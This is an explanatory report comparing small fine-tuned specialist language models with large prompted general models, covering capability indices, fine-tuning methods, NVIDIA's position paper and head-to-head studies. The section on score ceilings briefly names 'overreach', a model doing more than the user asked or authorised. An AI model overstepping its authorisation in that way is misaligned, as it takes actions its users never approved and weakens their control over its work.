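# Small Specialist Models and Large General Models for Deployed Language Tasks

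## What is being compared: model size, specialisation and capability

Organisations can use language models for routine jobs, such as sorting mail or checking invoices, in two ways. They can pay a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google for access to a large general model, which takes almost any request and needs only written instructions. Or they can take a small model, often one that anyone may download, and train it further on examples of a single job. Small models have improved quickly since 2023, and researchers and vendors disagree about how much of the work specialised small models can do, how much money they save, and whether the strongest models are the right choice for routine jobs. Some of that disagreement comes from treating a model's size, specialisation and capability as the same thing.

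### Language models and the jobs they do

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes how probable each possible next token is. Tokens are short words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks. To produce an answer, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs again, until it picks a token that marks the end. Providers usually charge by the token for both input and output. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers set during training and fixed while the model is in use. Open models range from about a hundred million parameters to more than a trillion.

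An agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop. The software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a database search or a function that issues a refund. The model can output a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and fills in its settings. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. The format is strict, so a missing bracket or a date in the wrong order can make the call fail.

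Deployed tasks vary in length. A sorting task assigns a customer's message one of perhaps a dozen labels. Extraction takes a document and returns a handful of fields, such as supplier, date and amount. Filling in a single tool call is about as short. Resolving an invoice takes more steps. The agent has to read it, find the purchase order, notice that the supplier billed for 120 units but delivered 100, draft a query, and then either post the payment or pass the case to a person. An early mistake affects every step after it.

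### Size

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), an NVIDIA position paper, defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and runs there fast enough to serve one user. It counts every other model as large. In 2025, the dividing line under this definition was roughly 10 billion parameters.

The line between small and large models moves, partly because devices improve and partly because developers find ways to fit larger models onto them. Quantisation, for example, stores each parameter in fewer bits, so an 8-billion-parameter model that takes about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter takes about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. *Intelligence at pocket scale* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), a set of tests for models on mobile phones, includes only models that fit into 8 gigabytes after quantisation. Laptops can run larger models. *Thinking Machines Ships Inkling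 2 Mini* (Faisal, 2026) describes a 26-billion-parameter model, released on 20 November 2026, that runs on a Mac with 32 gigabytes of memory.

Mixture-of-experts models are even harder to classify as small or large. Such a model divides many of its parameters into blocks and uses only a few blocks for each token. Its total size determines how much memory it needs, while its much smaller active size largely determines its speed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for each token. According to Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, it produces 40 to 60 tokens a second on a top-end Apple laptop chip, compared with 8 to 12 for a conventional 70-billion-parameter model. It is therefore small by the device test but large by parameter count. Calling a model "small" means little without giving its parameter count and a date.

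### Capability

Capability is how well a model performs, and it depends on more than size. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes an index that merges scores from 41 benchmarks (standard tests with a fixed way of scoring) into one number per model. The method comes from school testing, where pupils may sit different papers. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, a statistical fit can estimate each test's difficulty and each model's capability, and a good score on a harder test counts for more. The units are arbitrary; Epoch fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) at 150. Epoch likens the index to an IQ test because it aims to measure broad ability, and warns that a highly specialised model can score low despite being very capable in its own field.

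Small models can outperform large models released one or two years earlier. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, so guessing earns about 25%. In June 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4, which Epoch AI lists at 1.8 trillion parameters, scored 31% on it. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of May 2024, scored 49%. In May 2025 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with 8.2 billion parameters scored 61%, still well below the 83% that OpenAI's large model o3 had reached a month earlier.

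Epoch AI points out that the lag may be longer in real use, because developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks. Epoch's own index is a broader measure and gives a similar picture, though it also consists of benchmarks. On that index, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 121.7 and Microsoft's Phi-3-small, a 7.4-billion-parameter model from April 2024, scores 121.4, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

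The smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024, according to Scientific American. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Han, Liu and Sun (2024) define a model's density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the number it actually has. They found that the highest density among open models doubled about every 3.3 months from 2023 on, though they note that the rate depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models.

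Stored facts do not seem to follow this trend. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) separates skills such as reasoning and instruction-following, which better training packs into fewer parameters, from facts that cannot be worked out from other facts, such as the year a minor institution opened. Specifying one year out of 500 plausible ones takes about 9 bits, and estimates of what a model can store run from 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Li tested recall with 1,400 questions about facts ranging from famous to very obscure. Across 100 open models with known release dates, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and far below the 1.29 predicted by the density trend. Artificial Analysis's results on phone-sized models fit this. One 3-billion-parameter model solved 96% of a set of competition mathematics problems,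 while the model with the best factual recall in the group got 15% of a knowledge test right. The two tests differ in difficulty, so the gap is only suggestive. Stored facts matter most in deployed tasks where the input doesn't supply the facts needed. An invoice contains most of the facts needed to process it, but a question about an obscure customs rule does not contain the rule unless the software looks it up and adds it to the input.

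### Specialisation and how a model acquires it

Prompting is the simplest way to fit a model to a job, and it doesn't change the weights. Someone writes instructions ("assign this message to one of the following twelve categories and reply with the category name only") and the software sends them with every message. Using instructions alone is called zero-shot prompting, and adding a few worked examples makes it few-shot prompting. If the policy changes, someone can edit the instructions in a few minutes. But a 1,500-token prompt sent with each of a million messages adds 1.5 billion input tokens, not counting the messages themselves.

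Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. It uses inputs paired with correct outputs, often hundreds or thousands of pairs. The training program runs the model on an input and calculates the probability the model assigns to each token of the correct output. It then moves each weight a very small distance in the direction that would raise that probability. After many rounds, the engineers test the model on examples they kept out of training, because a model can score well on its training examples by memorising them. The instructions can then be much shorter, since the model has learned the categories and the format. The company loses flexibility, however, because adding a thirteenth category requires new examples and another training run. Research that Li reviews also found that recall of facts degrades across successive stages of fine-tuning.

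Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a form of fine-tuning that needs far less memory. A model keeps most of its parameters in large grids of numbers. A grid W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million numbers, and full fine-tuning may change all of them. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin grids, B with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, and the model computes with W + BA. Training takes less memory because A and B together hold only 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as W. The resulting file, called an adapter, is small enough that one copy of the base model can serve dozens of tasks, with the software swapping adapters between requests. BA can represent only a restricted set of changes to W, but that is often enough for a narrow task.

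Distillation uses a larger model, the teacher, to produce training examples for a smaller one, the student. The teacher answers many inputs, people or software discard the bad answers, and the student trains on the rest. The student can learn any of the teacher's mistakes that this filtering misses. A distilled model can still be a general model. For example, the 8.2-billion-parameter model in the GPQA comparison is Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B after DeepSeek trained it on reasoning text from its own, far larger R1. Distillation yields a specialist only when the examples all come from one task or a narrow family of tasks. In the rest of this report, a specialist is a model that has had further training on one task or a narrow family of tasks, and a general model is one that takes any request and relies on its instructions alone.

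### Four cells

Size and specialisation are separate choices, which gives four combinations. Here they are for a company that wants to extract fields from invoices.

| | General | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| **Small** | An 8-billion-parameter open model with a prompt that lists the fields | The same model after fine-tuning on 5,000 past invoices |
| **Large** | A provider's flagship model with the same prompt | A large model after fine-tuning on the same 5,000 invoices |

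Many arguments about small and large models compare a small specialist with a large general model, the top right and bottom left cells. This changes size and specialisation at once, so it can't show how much either matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the small general model gets 78% of invoices right, the small specialist 93%, the large general model 90% and the large specialist 95%. The small specialist beats the large general model by three points, yet greater size adds twelve points for the general models and two for the specialists, while specialisation adds fifteen points to the small model and five to the large one. If the company can buy only the small specialist or the large general model, the three-point lead is still the number it needs, but it is no basis for predicting results on the next task. Comparing a new small model with a two-year-old large one also mixes in the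 effect of two years of progress.

Small general models, in the top left cell, deserve more attention than they tend to get. They need no training examples, and providers price them well below their flagships. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano, released in March 2026, scores 146.5, and Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's largest model seven months earlier, scores 144.3. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the two appear about level. (OpenAI does not publish nano's parameter count, so it is unclear whether it passes the consumer-device test.) Among models that do fit on a phone, the best in Artificial Analysis's August 2026 tests scored 77% on tool calling without tuning for any particular company's tools. The same firm notes that small models rarely finish the long, multi-step tasks in benchmarks built for the strongest models, and score near zero on those benchmarks.

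A company choosing a small general model also has to consider how long it can wait for an answer. One 3-billion-parameter model tied for first place in the phone tests with an average score of 63, but its score fell to 18 when each answer was limited to one minute on an iPhone 17 Pro, because it usually ran out of time before it finished reasoning.

### Score against capability

Imagine a graph for one task, with the general capability of the model along the bottom and the share of cases it gets right up the side. For most tests the points form an S: flat near zero, then a climb, then flat near the top. Epoch AI's index assumes this shape. For a model of capability C and a test of difficulty D, the expected score is

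score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where α, always positive, sets how steep the climb is. When C equals D the score is 50%. Two of Epoch's benchmarks, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, have the same difficulty, 145.4, and different slopes, 0.21 and 0.08. A model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML.

The minimum threshold is the capability below which a model fails a task too often to be useful. Under the formula, it depends on how much failure the user will accept. On a task with ARC-AGI's curve, a model needs a capability score of about 152 to succeed 80% of the time and about 159 to succeed 95% of the time. On a task with WeirdML's curve, it needs about 163 and 182. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) scores 161. A business task will not follow a benchmark's curve exactly, but two tasks of equal average difficulty can still have very different thresholds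 when a company requires few errors.

The plateau is at the other end, where extra capability no longer improves the result. It may mean that no better result is possible on the task, or only that the test is too easy to show an improvement. A reversal is a fall in the score as capability keeps rising. The literature uses "ceiling" for both, which is unfortunate because they call for different decisions. A stronger model only wastes money on a plateau, but past a reversal it would be the wrong choice even if it were free. One possible cause of a reversal is overreach, when a model does more than the user asked or authorised. Epoch's formula can represent a threshold and a plateau but not a reversal, because with α positive the curve only rises, and any fall in the data has to count as noise. Evidence of reversals therefore has to come from experiments on particular tasks.

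A specialist lies above this curve because fine-tuning can raise a model's score on one task substantially while its general capability stays the same or drops slightly. Whether small specialists can replace large general models depends partly on how far fine-tuning can raise that score.

That leaves four questions for the evidence:

- Sufficiency: for how much of the work that companies give to language models does a small specialist do well enough?
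- Threshold: do some tasks have a minimum capability that no amount of tuning gets a small model past, and which tasks are they?
- Ceiling: where does extra capability stop helping, and does it ever make results worse?
- Cost: what does each option cost per completed task, once retries, checks and the cases that go to a larger model or a person are in the total?

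## The argument that small specialists can do most of the work

In June 2025 Peter Belcak of NVIDIA and seven co-authors made the general case for small specialists in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*. An agent's software sends a language model requests, known as calls, such as "which of these tools fits this message?" Resolving one invoice may take a dozen calls. Agents usually send them all to the same large general model, but Belcak and his colleagues think most should go to small models.

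*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* argues that small models are powerful enough for the language work in agents, suit it better than large models do, and are necessarily cheaper for "the vast majority" of it because of their size. It estimates that they cost 10 to 30 times less to serve. An agent would use small models by default and turn to a large one for open conversation or general reasoning. The paper contains no new experiment. Peter Belcak, its first author, called it a position piece that brings together existing observations, in a reading-group talk that appears in Arize's *NVIDIA’s Peter Belcak Distills Why Small Language Models are the Future*.

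### What agents ask of a model

The first argument is that agents use very little of what a large model can do. An agent's software sends the model long fixed instructions and accepts only a few kinds of answer. A company that uses a large model to process invoices therefore pays for a wide range of abilities, then writes careful prompts to keep the model from using most of them. Belcak and colleagues infer that a small model tuned for those prompts would be enough. That doesn't quite follow, because a narrow job can still be hard. Judging whether a command is safe to run on a company's server takes broad knowledge of what commands do, even though the answer is only yes or no.

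The second argument is that tool calls need a strict format, and Belcak and colleagues expect a model trained on one format to make fewer formatting mistakes than a general model that has learned many. But software can enforce a format on a model of any size by blocking, at each step, every token that would break it. A correctly formatted call can also be wrong. Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, tested nine models on an agent that controls lights, locks and other devices in a real home and a real office. Some test requests named a device that the building did not have, and the right response was to do nothing. The models issued 70 commands in reply to such requests, and 53 of these named a device the building did have, other than the one the user meant, so a check for valid device names would not have caught them.

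Ordinary use of an agent can also produce the data to train a specialist. A company can save the inputs and outputs of each model call, discard those from failed runs, and train on the rest. As in any distillation, though, some of the large model's mistakes will get through, because a run can succeed despite a bad step.

Belcak and colleagues argue that small models are already capable enough, and they list several that have matched larger ones. Some of the comparisons are with older models. Hugging Face's SmolLM2 models, for example, have at most 1.7 billion parameters and match 70-billion-parameter models from two years earlier, which is weak evidence that they can match the large models a company could buy instead. Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model specialised for tool calling, is better evidence because it outscored GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at that task.

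One item on the list is a mistake. Belcak and colleagues write that, through structured reasoning, models of 1 to 3 billion parameters have rivalled models of more than 30 billion on mathematics. They cite *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022), but their reference list gives the title as ending in "small language models". The paper's main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-3 family, which is not small.

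### The estimates for three agents

An appendix to the position paper estimates what share of the calls in three open-source agents small specialists could handle reliably.

| Agent | What it does | Work for small specialists | Work that still favours a large model | Estimated replaceable share of calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Imitates a software company, with agents as product manager, architect, engineer and tester | Routine code, documents that follow a template | System design, adaptive planning, debugging | 60% |
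| Open Operator | Automates workflows that a user defines | Simple commands, routing, templated messages | Multi-step reasoning, keeping track of a conversation | 40% |
| Cradle | Operates a computer by reading screenshots and simulating a user's input | Repetitive steps, click sequences learned in advance | Changing interfaces, unexpected errors | 70% |

For each agent, Belcak and colleagues describe the kinds of calls it makes, sort them into easier and harder ones, and estimate what percentage small models could handle. They do not report how many calls of each kind the agent makes or how they arrived at the percentage. They also did not replace any calls with a small model, so there is no success rate to check. The percentages are informed judgements based on reading about what each agent does.

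Even if the estimates are accurate, they support the thesis unevenly. Open Operator's 40% is well short of "the vast majority". Cradle, which has the highest estimate, depends on reading screenshots, but the paper mostly sets aside models that take images as input. The remaining calls may also be the long, expensive ones, so replacing 60% of calls could save much less than 60% of the bill.

*Agents that Matter* (2026) has since tested actual replacements in a system of several cooperating agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. It moved some of the agents to open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. Moving one agent changed the success rate on a planning test by only a few points and cut token use by 14 to 25%. When more agents were replaced, the results depended on the substitute. With Llama-3.1-8B, the system stayed near its original score through three replacements, while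 Qwen3 models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters left it 5 to 6 points lower. A 3-billion-parameter model produced almost no useful actions. Because Flash-Lite is already a light model, the experiment can't show what happens when a small model replaces a flagship.

Kasnesis and colleagues came closer to checking the estimates, because they measured each kind of call in a working agent separately. Their home-automation agent makes five kinds of call. Two assign a label, one turns a request into device commands, one plans and one writes code. An untuned open model with 26 billion parameters, about 4 billion of them active for each token, showed no statistically significant difference from either hosted Anthropic model on any kind of call except writing code. The evidence for a tie on device commands is weak, because Claude Sonnet 5 did better in all five cases where it and the open model differed.

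Results were weaker below 10 billion parameters, the position paper's rough dividing line between small and large models. Models of that size kept up with Sonnet on the two labelling calls, but the best of them got 82% of the device commands right against Sonnet's 99%, and 52% of the plans against 84%. The share of the work that small models can take over therefore depends heavily on which models count as small, though tuning might raise it.

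### Converting an agent call by call

Belcak and colleagues also describe how a company could move an existing agent to small specialists:

1. Log every call that is not part of the conversation with the user, including the prompt, the output and the contents of tool calls. Encrypt the logs, restrict access and remove users' identities.
2. Once there are enough examples, remove personal, medical and other sensitive information. The rule of thumb is 10,000 to 100,000 examples.
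3. Run clustering software, which groups similar records without preset labels, to find recurring tasks such as recognising a user's intent or summarising one type of document.
4. Choose candidate small models for each task by their abilities, benchmark results, licences and memory needs.
5. Fine-tune each candidate on the examples for its task, with LoRA or full fine-tuning, or by distillation from the large model.
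6. Retrain the specialists, and the router that decides which model gets each call, as new data arrive, going back to step 2 or step 4 as needed.

The rule of thumb limits which tasks qualify, because infrequent tasks produce examples slowly. An agent that makes 50 calls of one kind per day takes 200 days to log 10,000 examples and about five and a half years to log 100,000. At 5,000 calls a day, the same amounts take two days and 20 days. Fine-tuning can work with fewer examples, but the procedure best suits tasks that an agent performs often.

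It also has no step for testing a specialist against the large model on fresh cases before the switch. Kasnesis and colleagues, who set out to apply the same idea, focused on that test and then ran the whole system with a person judging the results. The system completed 39 of 43 requests both when Claude Sonnet 5 handled every call and when Sonnet did only the planning and the code. The live run revealed faults that tests of single calls had missed. For example, one of the framework's functions always returned an empty list, so a correctly written program that averaged sensor readings would always report zero.

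The sixth step introduces the router but doesn't explain how to build one. In the home-automation agent, the router was just a setting, because the type of each call is always known in advance. But a setting can't detect an unusually hard case within an easy type of call. That takes another model or some other check, which can also make mistakes.

### The scaling-law objection

Belcak and colleagues describe the main opposing view, that a large model will always outperform a small one of the same generation on any language task, however narrow. One argument for this view is based on scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction errors shrink as its parameters and training data grow. The other is that large models have a broader understanding. Some research suggests that they represent different languages and kinds of data together in a shared internal "semantic hub", which small models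 may not have room for. This breadth might help a large model sort customer messages better because it can handle sarcasm, regional idiom and unfamiliar products.

Much of the thesis would hold even if this objection were entirely correct. A company needs a model that is good enough, and if the small one gets 99.0% of messages right and the large one 99.2%, few companies will pay much for the difference. The large model's advantage matters where the small model falls short of the accuracy the company requires, or where each error is expensive. The objection does weaken the stronger claim that small models are inherently the better choice. Belcak and colleagues respond to the objection by pointing to fine-tuning, architecture, reasoning at run time and breaking tasks into simpler ones.

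### Fine-tuning and architecture

Their most important reply is that a company can easily tune a small model to the reliability it needs, and that scaling-law studies leave tuning out. The second half of this is wrong. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, studied exactly that, and their paper is in the position paper's own reference list. They trained models of many sizes on ordinary text, tuned them on Python code and compared them with models of the same size that had seen only Python. The comparison yields the "effective data transferred", D_T, which is the extra Python a model without the earlier training would have needed to do equally well. When tuning data were scarce, they found

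D_T = k · D_F^0.18 · N^0.38

where D_F is the amount of tuning data, N is the number of parameters and k is a constant. Making the model 10 times larger multiplies D_T by 10^0.38, or about 2.4. Getting the same gain from data takes about 100 times as much of it, since 100^0.18 is about 2.3. The study covers a single pair of subjects and measures prediction error, so the exponents will not carry over to invoices.

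Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, found a similar pattern in translation and summarisation with models of 1 to 16 billion parameters. In their formula the error after tuning is

error = A / (N^α · D^β) + E

where D is the amount of tuning data, E is the error that no amount of scale removes, and A, α and β depend on the task. More tuning data narrow the gap between a small and a large model, because they shrink the part of the error that depends on size, but the larger model stays ahead.

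Both studies compare tuned models with each other, but a company's alternative to a tuned small model is often a large model with a prompt. Belcak said in a talk published by Arize that tuning a large model quickly becomes expensive, so teams fall back on prompting. A tuned small model may well beat a prompted large one, and that would be consistent with the scaling laws. Belcak's argument is a good account of what companies can afford, but it doesn't refute the claim that size helps.

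The architecture reply is weaker. The position paper argues that scaling-law studies keep a model's design fixed and vary its size, while recent work has found designs that help small models in particular. One of its two examples is NVIDIA's own Nemotron-H family. These models are hybrids in which some layers use attention, which compares each token with all the earlier ones, and others use Mamba, which carries forward a running summary and so takes less computation on long texts. In *Nemotron-H* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter hybrid was roughly as accurate as a conventional model trained on the same data, beating it on 7 of 15 tests and coming within a point on 4 more. NVIDIA also built a 56-billion-parameter version, which beat a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 4 of the 10 tests they shared. By June 2026 it had used the hybrid design in a 550-billion-parameter model, described in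 *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Large models can use the hybrid design too, so it gives small ones no lasting edge.

### Reasoning at run time

A model can often do better by writing out intermediate steps before it answers, or by making several attempts. Each step costs less on a small model, so Belcak and colleagues expect that a company could reach whatever reliability it needs by letting the small model reason for longer.

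*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested five sizes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a family that the position paper praises, on more than 4,000 problems per model size. The chance of a correct answer fell exponentially as problems got longer, roughly as e^(−n/n₀), where n is the size of the problem and n₀ measures how large a problem a model can handle before it starts to fail. Larger models had a larger n₀. If one model's n₀ is twice another's, the larger model has a 99% chance of solving a problem that the smaller one solves 98% of the time, but a 50% chance on a problem that the smaller one solves 25% of the time. Larger and smaller models used about the same number of tokens, so on short problems small models get nearly the same accuracy for less money because their tokens are cheaper. On long problems, the small models' reasoning did not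 make up for their size.

Experiments on competition mathematics in *Kinetics* (2025) also count against the reply. With the total computing budget held fixed, replacing a model below 14 billion parameters with a larger one helped more than giving it extra attempts. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that longer reasoning can even lower accuracy on some tasks. Longer reasoning also takes time, which Artificial Analysis's phone tests limited to one minute.

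### Who does the decomposing

The last reply concerns the semantic hub. Agents break complex problems into subtasks, and Belcak and colleagues argue that these are too simple for broad understanding to help much with any one of them.

Experiments by Zhou and colleagues show a limit of splitting tasks into simpler steps. Their method prompts a model to list simpler subquestions and then answer them in order, adding each answer to the next prompt. On a test that translates commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions, accuracy rose from about 16% with ordinary step-by-step prompting to 99.7%. On school mathematics problems it rose only from 60.9% to 62.4%. The commands can be split up by a simple rule, unlike the mathematics problems. When the researchers split the failed mathematics problems by hand, the model could solve almost all of them. Most of the difficulty lay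 in working out the steps, so decomposition shifts that difficulty to whatever splits up the problem.

For a routine process like the invoice agent's, a software developer can work out the steps once and write them into code. Each call is then simple, so the reply holds up well. Belcak stressed in his talk that much of the coordination in established business processes is already ordinary code.

An open-ended request needs a model to make a new plan each time. In the home-automation agent, the planning calls turned a user's request into a set of small programs, and the best model under 10 billion parameters got about half of them right. Belcak advises keeping a strong general model for deciding and planning. He has also worked on using smaller models for this, and NVIDIA's page of his posts includes one on training small models to coordinate others.

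Evidence on teams of small models is mixed. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* found that teams made up of one coordinating model and a few specialised helpers consistently beat much larger single models on tasks that rely heavily on tools. *Rethinking Scale* (2026) tested open models under 10 billion parameters, and its results favoured a single agent with tools. Splitting the work among several agents added overhead and brought little improvement.

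### Published responses

Belcak and colleagues asked for criticism and promised to publish all correspondence. NVIDIA's page for the correspondence contains one exchange, from 8 July 2025, and a notice about a backlog. The correspondent, Alexei Novikov, liked the paper and suggested that it address the view that reasoning models will make carefully built workflows unnecessary. He added that many financial institutions cannot send personal data or business secrets to an outside provider. A small model on their own machines may be their only option, whatever its accuracy.

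NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the argument. In its summary of the paper, it recommends its own Nemotron models and NeMo software for putting the idea into practice, although the project page has a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, a 2025 survey, also adopts small models as the default for most agent work, but it relies on technical reports and public benchmarks, much the same kind of evidence as the original paper.

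The most direct challenge to this argument came from PayPal in October 2026. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested four Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on four tasks that support an agent's main model: approving shell commands, recalling relevant past messages, deciding what to store in memory, and choosing a tool. To pass a task, a model had to beat a mark based on inexpensive conventional software by more than the statistical uncertainty. None of the 16 combinations of model and task passed, and neither did 12 combinations with Llama models. On command approval, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrongly approved 46% of the commands it should have held back, against a limit of 17%.

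Some of the failures look fixable. When no available tool fitted the request, the models' internal probabilities usually reflected that, even in a model that almost always picked a tool anyway, so a different cut-off would recover most of those cases. Ordinary software also helped. When a keyword search first narrowed 419 past messages to 20, the 4-billion-parameter model put 49% of the relevant messages in its top five, compared with 35% without the search and 44% for the search alone.

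Hu and Ramachandran did no fine-tuning because they wanted to know whether small models are good enough as released. The models they tested fell short on these tasks. This result doesn't refute the position paper's main claim, which is about specialists, but a company that skips fine-tuning can't rely on that claim.

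## Head-to-head tests of tuned small models against prompted large ones

Testing the claim that small specialist models can replace large general ones requires running both on the same cases. Researchers have published many such comparisons since 2024, most with the same design. They tune a small open model on labelled examples, test it on held-out examples, and give the same test cases to a provider's large model with a written prompt. The small model usually scores higher, but these comparisons don't separate the effect of size from the effect of specialisation.

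The first head-to-head tests were on text classification. *Trained Miniatures* (Bhola, Nandwani and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the company SuperAGI, summarises three studies from 2024. Bucher and Martini found that tuned BERT-type models, which assign labels rather than write text, beat GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude Opus prompted without examples. Pecher and colleagues found that tuned small models often needed only 10 to 1,000 labelled examples to match larger ones. Edwards and Camacho-Collados found that tuned models still beat large models on 16 datasets when the large models' prompts included a few examples. The large models in these studies are now several generations old, but researchers have since repeated the comparison with models from 2026 and extended it to tool calls, translation, compliance review and engineering problems.

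### Labelling text

Christou and Tsoumakas (2026), in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, ran one of the largest recent tests, on relation extraction. In this task, a model receives a sentence with two marked names and picks the relation between them from a fixed list, or outputs that there is none. If a sentence mentions Headley "graduating from Northrop High School", the correct label for the two names is "educatedAt". They tuned five open models, with 360 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200,000 examples each, and compared them with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose prompts listed the allowed labels but gave no worked examples.

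The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the relations a model reports that are correct) and recall (the share of the true relations that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Averaged over seven collections of news, web and Wikipedia text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached an F1 of 0.66 and GPT-5.4 reached 0.69, while a tuned Qwen2.5 model with only half a billion parameters reached 0.83. F1 combines precision and recall. For example, a model that reports 120 relations and gets 80 right, out of 100 present in the text, has a precision of 0.67, a recall of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.73.

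Each of the small model's prompts contained two worked examples, which the large models did not get. To address this difference, Christou and Tsoumakas tuned and tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama model without examples, and it scored 0.82. The half-billion-parameter model, tuned and tested the same way, scored only 0.71, two points above GPT-5.4. Tuning with examples in the prompt also made the smallest models depend on them. Models with half a billion parameters or fewer averaged 0.78 when tested with the examples and 0.37 without them.

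The advantage of tuning looks solid, and it does not depend on recent progress in small language models. Christou and Tsoumakas also used labelled examples to tune RoBERTa separately for each collection. RoBERTa is an older classifier with 125 million parameters that can only choose among fixed labels, and it averaged 0.83 too.

Those examples partly teach the annotators' conventions. One collection labels the founding of a company "org:founded", and another uses "inception" for much the same thing. A general model that sees only a list of label names has to infer where the annotators drew the lines between similar relations. This can matter a lot. On passages from fiction, where the study found its largest gap, the best small model scored 0.75 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.32. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, had written the labels for these passages, and 90 of the 137 it used were not on the list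 it was given. When Christou and Tsoumakas rescored the test with only the 48 intended labels, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.44 and the small model's barely changed. Biographical sentences labeled by humans provide a cleaner check, and on those the best small model scored 0.92 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.83. About 23% of these test sentences also appeared in the training data, but removing them lowered both scores by about one point.

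Conventions matter just as much in *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*, a 2026 study that tests a scheme of 51 subcategories for sensitive documents. Its tuned model beat large general models by 15 to 20 percentage points, though at 27 billion parameters it is too large to count as small by the 2025 definition. Compared with carefully prompting the same model, tuning added 8.7 points on the main category and 29.2 points on keeping to the list of subcategories. GPT-5 often produced subcategory names that were not on the list. Software that blocks outputs outside the list would remove some of the tuned model's advantage without training.

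General models have a different handicap in Maltese, because most of them trained on little or no text in the language. *MELABenchv1* (Micallef and Borg, 2025) tested 55 open models on 11 tasks, from sorting news by topic to summarising European Union laws, and compared them with three tuned models of 126 to 300 million parameters. The tuned models won on every task for which they had training data, except that some prompted models beat the weakest tuned one at judging sentiment. Adding one worked example to the prompts narrowed the gap but rarely closed it.

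The most important factor for the general models was whether they had trained on Maltese. Larger models seemed to do better, but this trend weakened or reversed once Micallef and Borg excluded models known to have trained on Maltese. None of the 55 models had more than 15 billion parameters, so the study is better evidence about specialisation than about size.

In a small side test with 100 cases per task, GPT-4o did clearly worse than the 300-million-parameter specialist at translating English into Maltese, about equally well at writing headlines, and clearly better at turning data records into sentences. The specialist had trained on a million sentence pairs for translation and about 13,000 examples for the data records. The data-record examples were noisy machine translations, which may be why it did worse there. Two of the 11 tasks had no training set, so Micallef and Borg could not build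 specialists for them.

### High scores from doubtful tests

The largest reported win for a small model is on ToolBench, a benchmark built from more than 16,000 real online services. The model has to choose services and call them in the right order to meet a user's request. Jhandi, Kazi and colleagues at Amazon Web Services tuned OPT-350M, a 350-million-parameter model that Meta released in 2022, on 187,542 examples. Their paper, *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling* (2025), reports that the tuned model passed 77.55% of 1,100 test requests, against 26.00% for ChatGPT and 2.73% for Claude.

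There are reasons to doubt that the gap is real. The rivals all date from around 2023, when the benchmark came out. ChatGPT also graded the written sequence of steps without requiring the calls to run on live services, so a plausible sequence that would have failed in practice could pass.

ChatGPT's pass rate fell from 33% on the simplest requests to 5% on the hardest, which combine several tools. The tuned model scored 78.5% on the simplest and 80.0% on the hardest. It is odd for a tiny model to do slightly better on harder requests, which suggests that the grading rewards something other than handling difficulty, such as using the expected format.

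Jhandi and colleagues attribute the win to specialisation and describe all the rivals as models with broad, general training. But one rival, ToolLLaMA, is a 7-billion-parameter specialist tuned on ToolBench data, and its best pass rate was 30%. Specialisation alone cannot explain a 47-point lead over another specialist for the same benchmark. The gap may come from the training recipe or the test setup, and the paper does not separate their effects.

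A PayPal study shows that a model can have high overall accuracy and still fail on the cases that matter most. In *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models with Hybrid Post-Processing*, Manoharan, Nallusamy and colleagues (2026) tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to review transcripts of an automated debt-collection agent's calls. For each call, the model fills in 18 fields, such as whether the agent disclosed that it was an AI. The paper reports 219 labelled examples, although its training and validation sets add up to 209. A human expert checked the model's output on 53 new transcripts and marked 83% of the evaluations correct.

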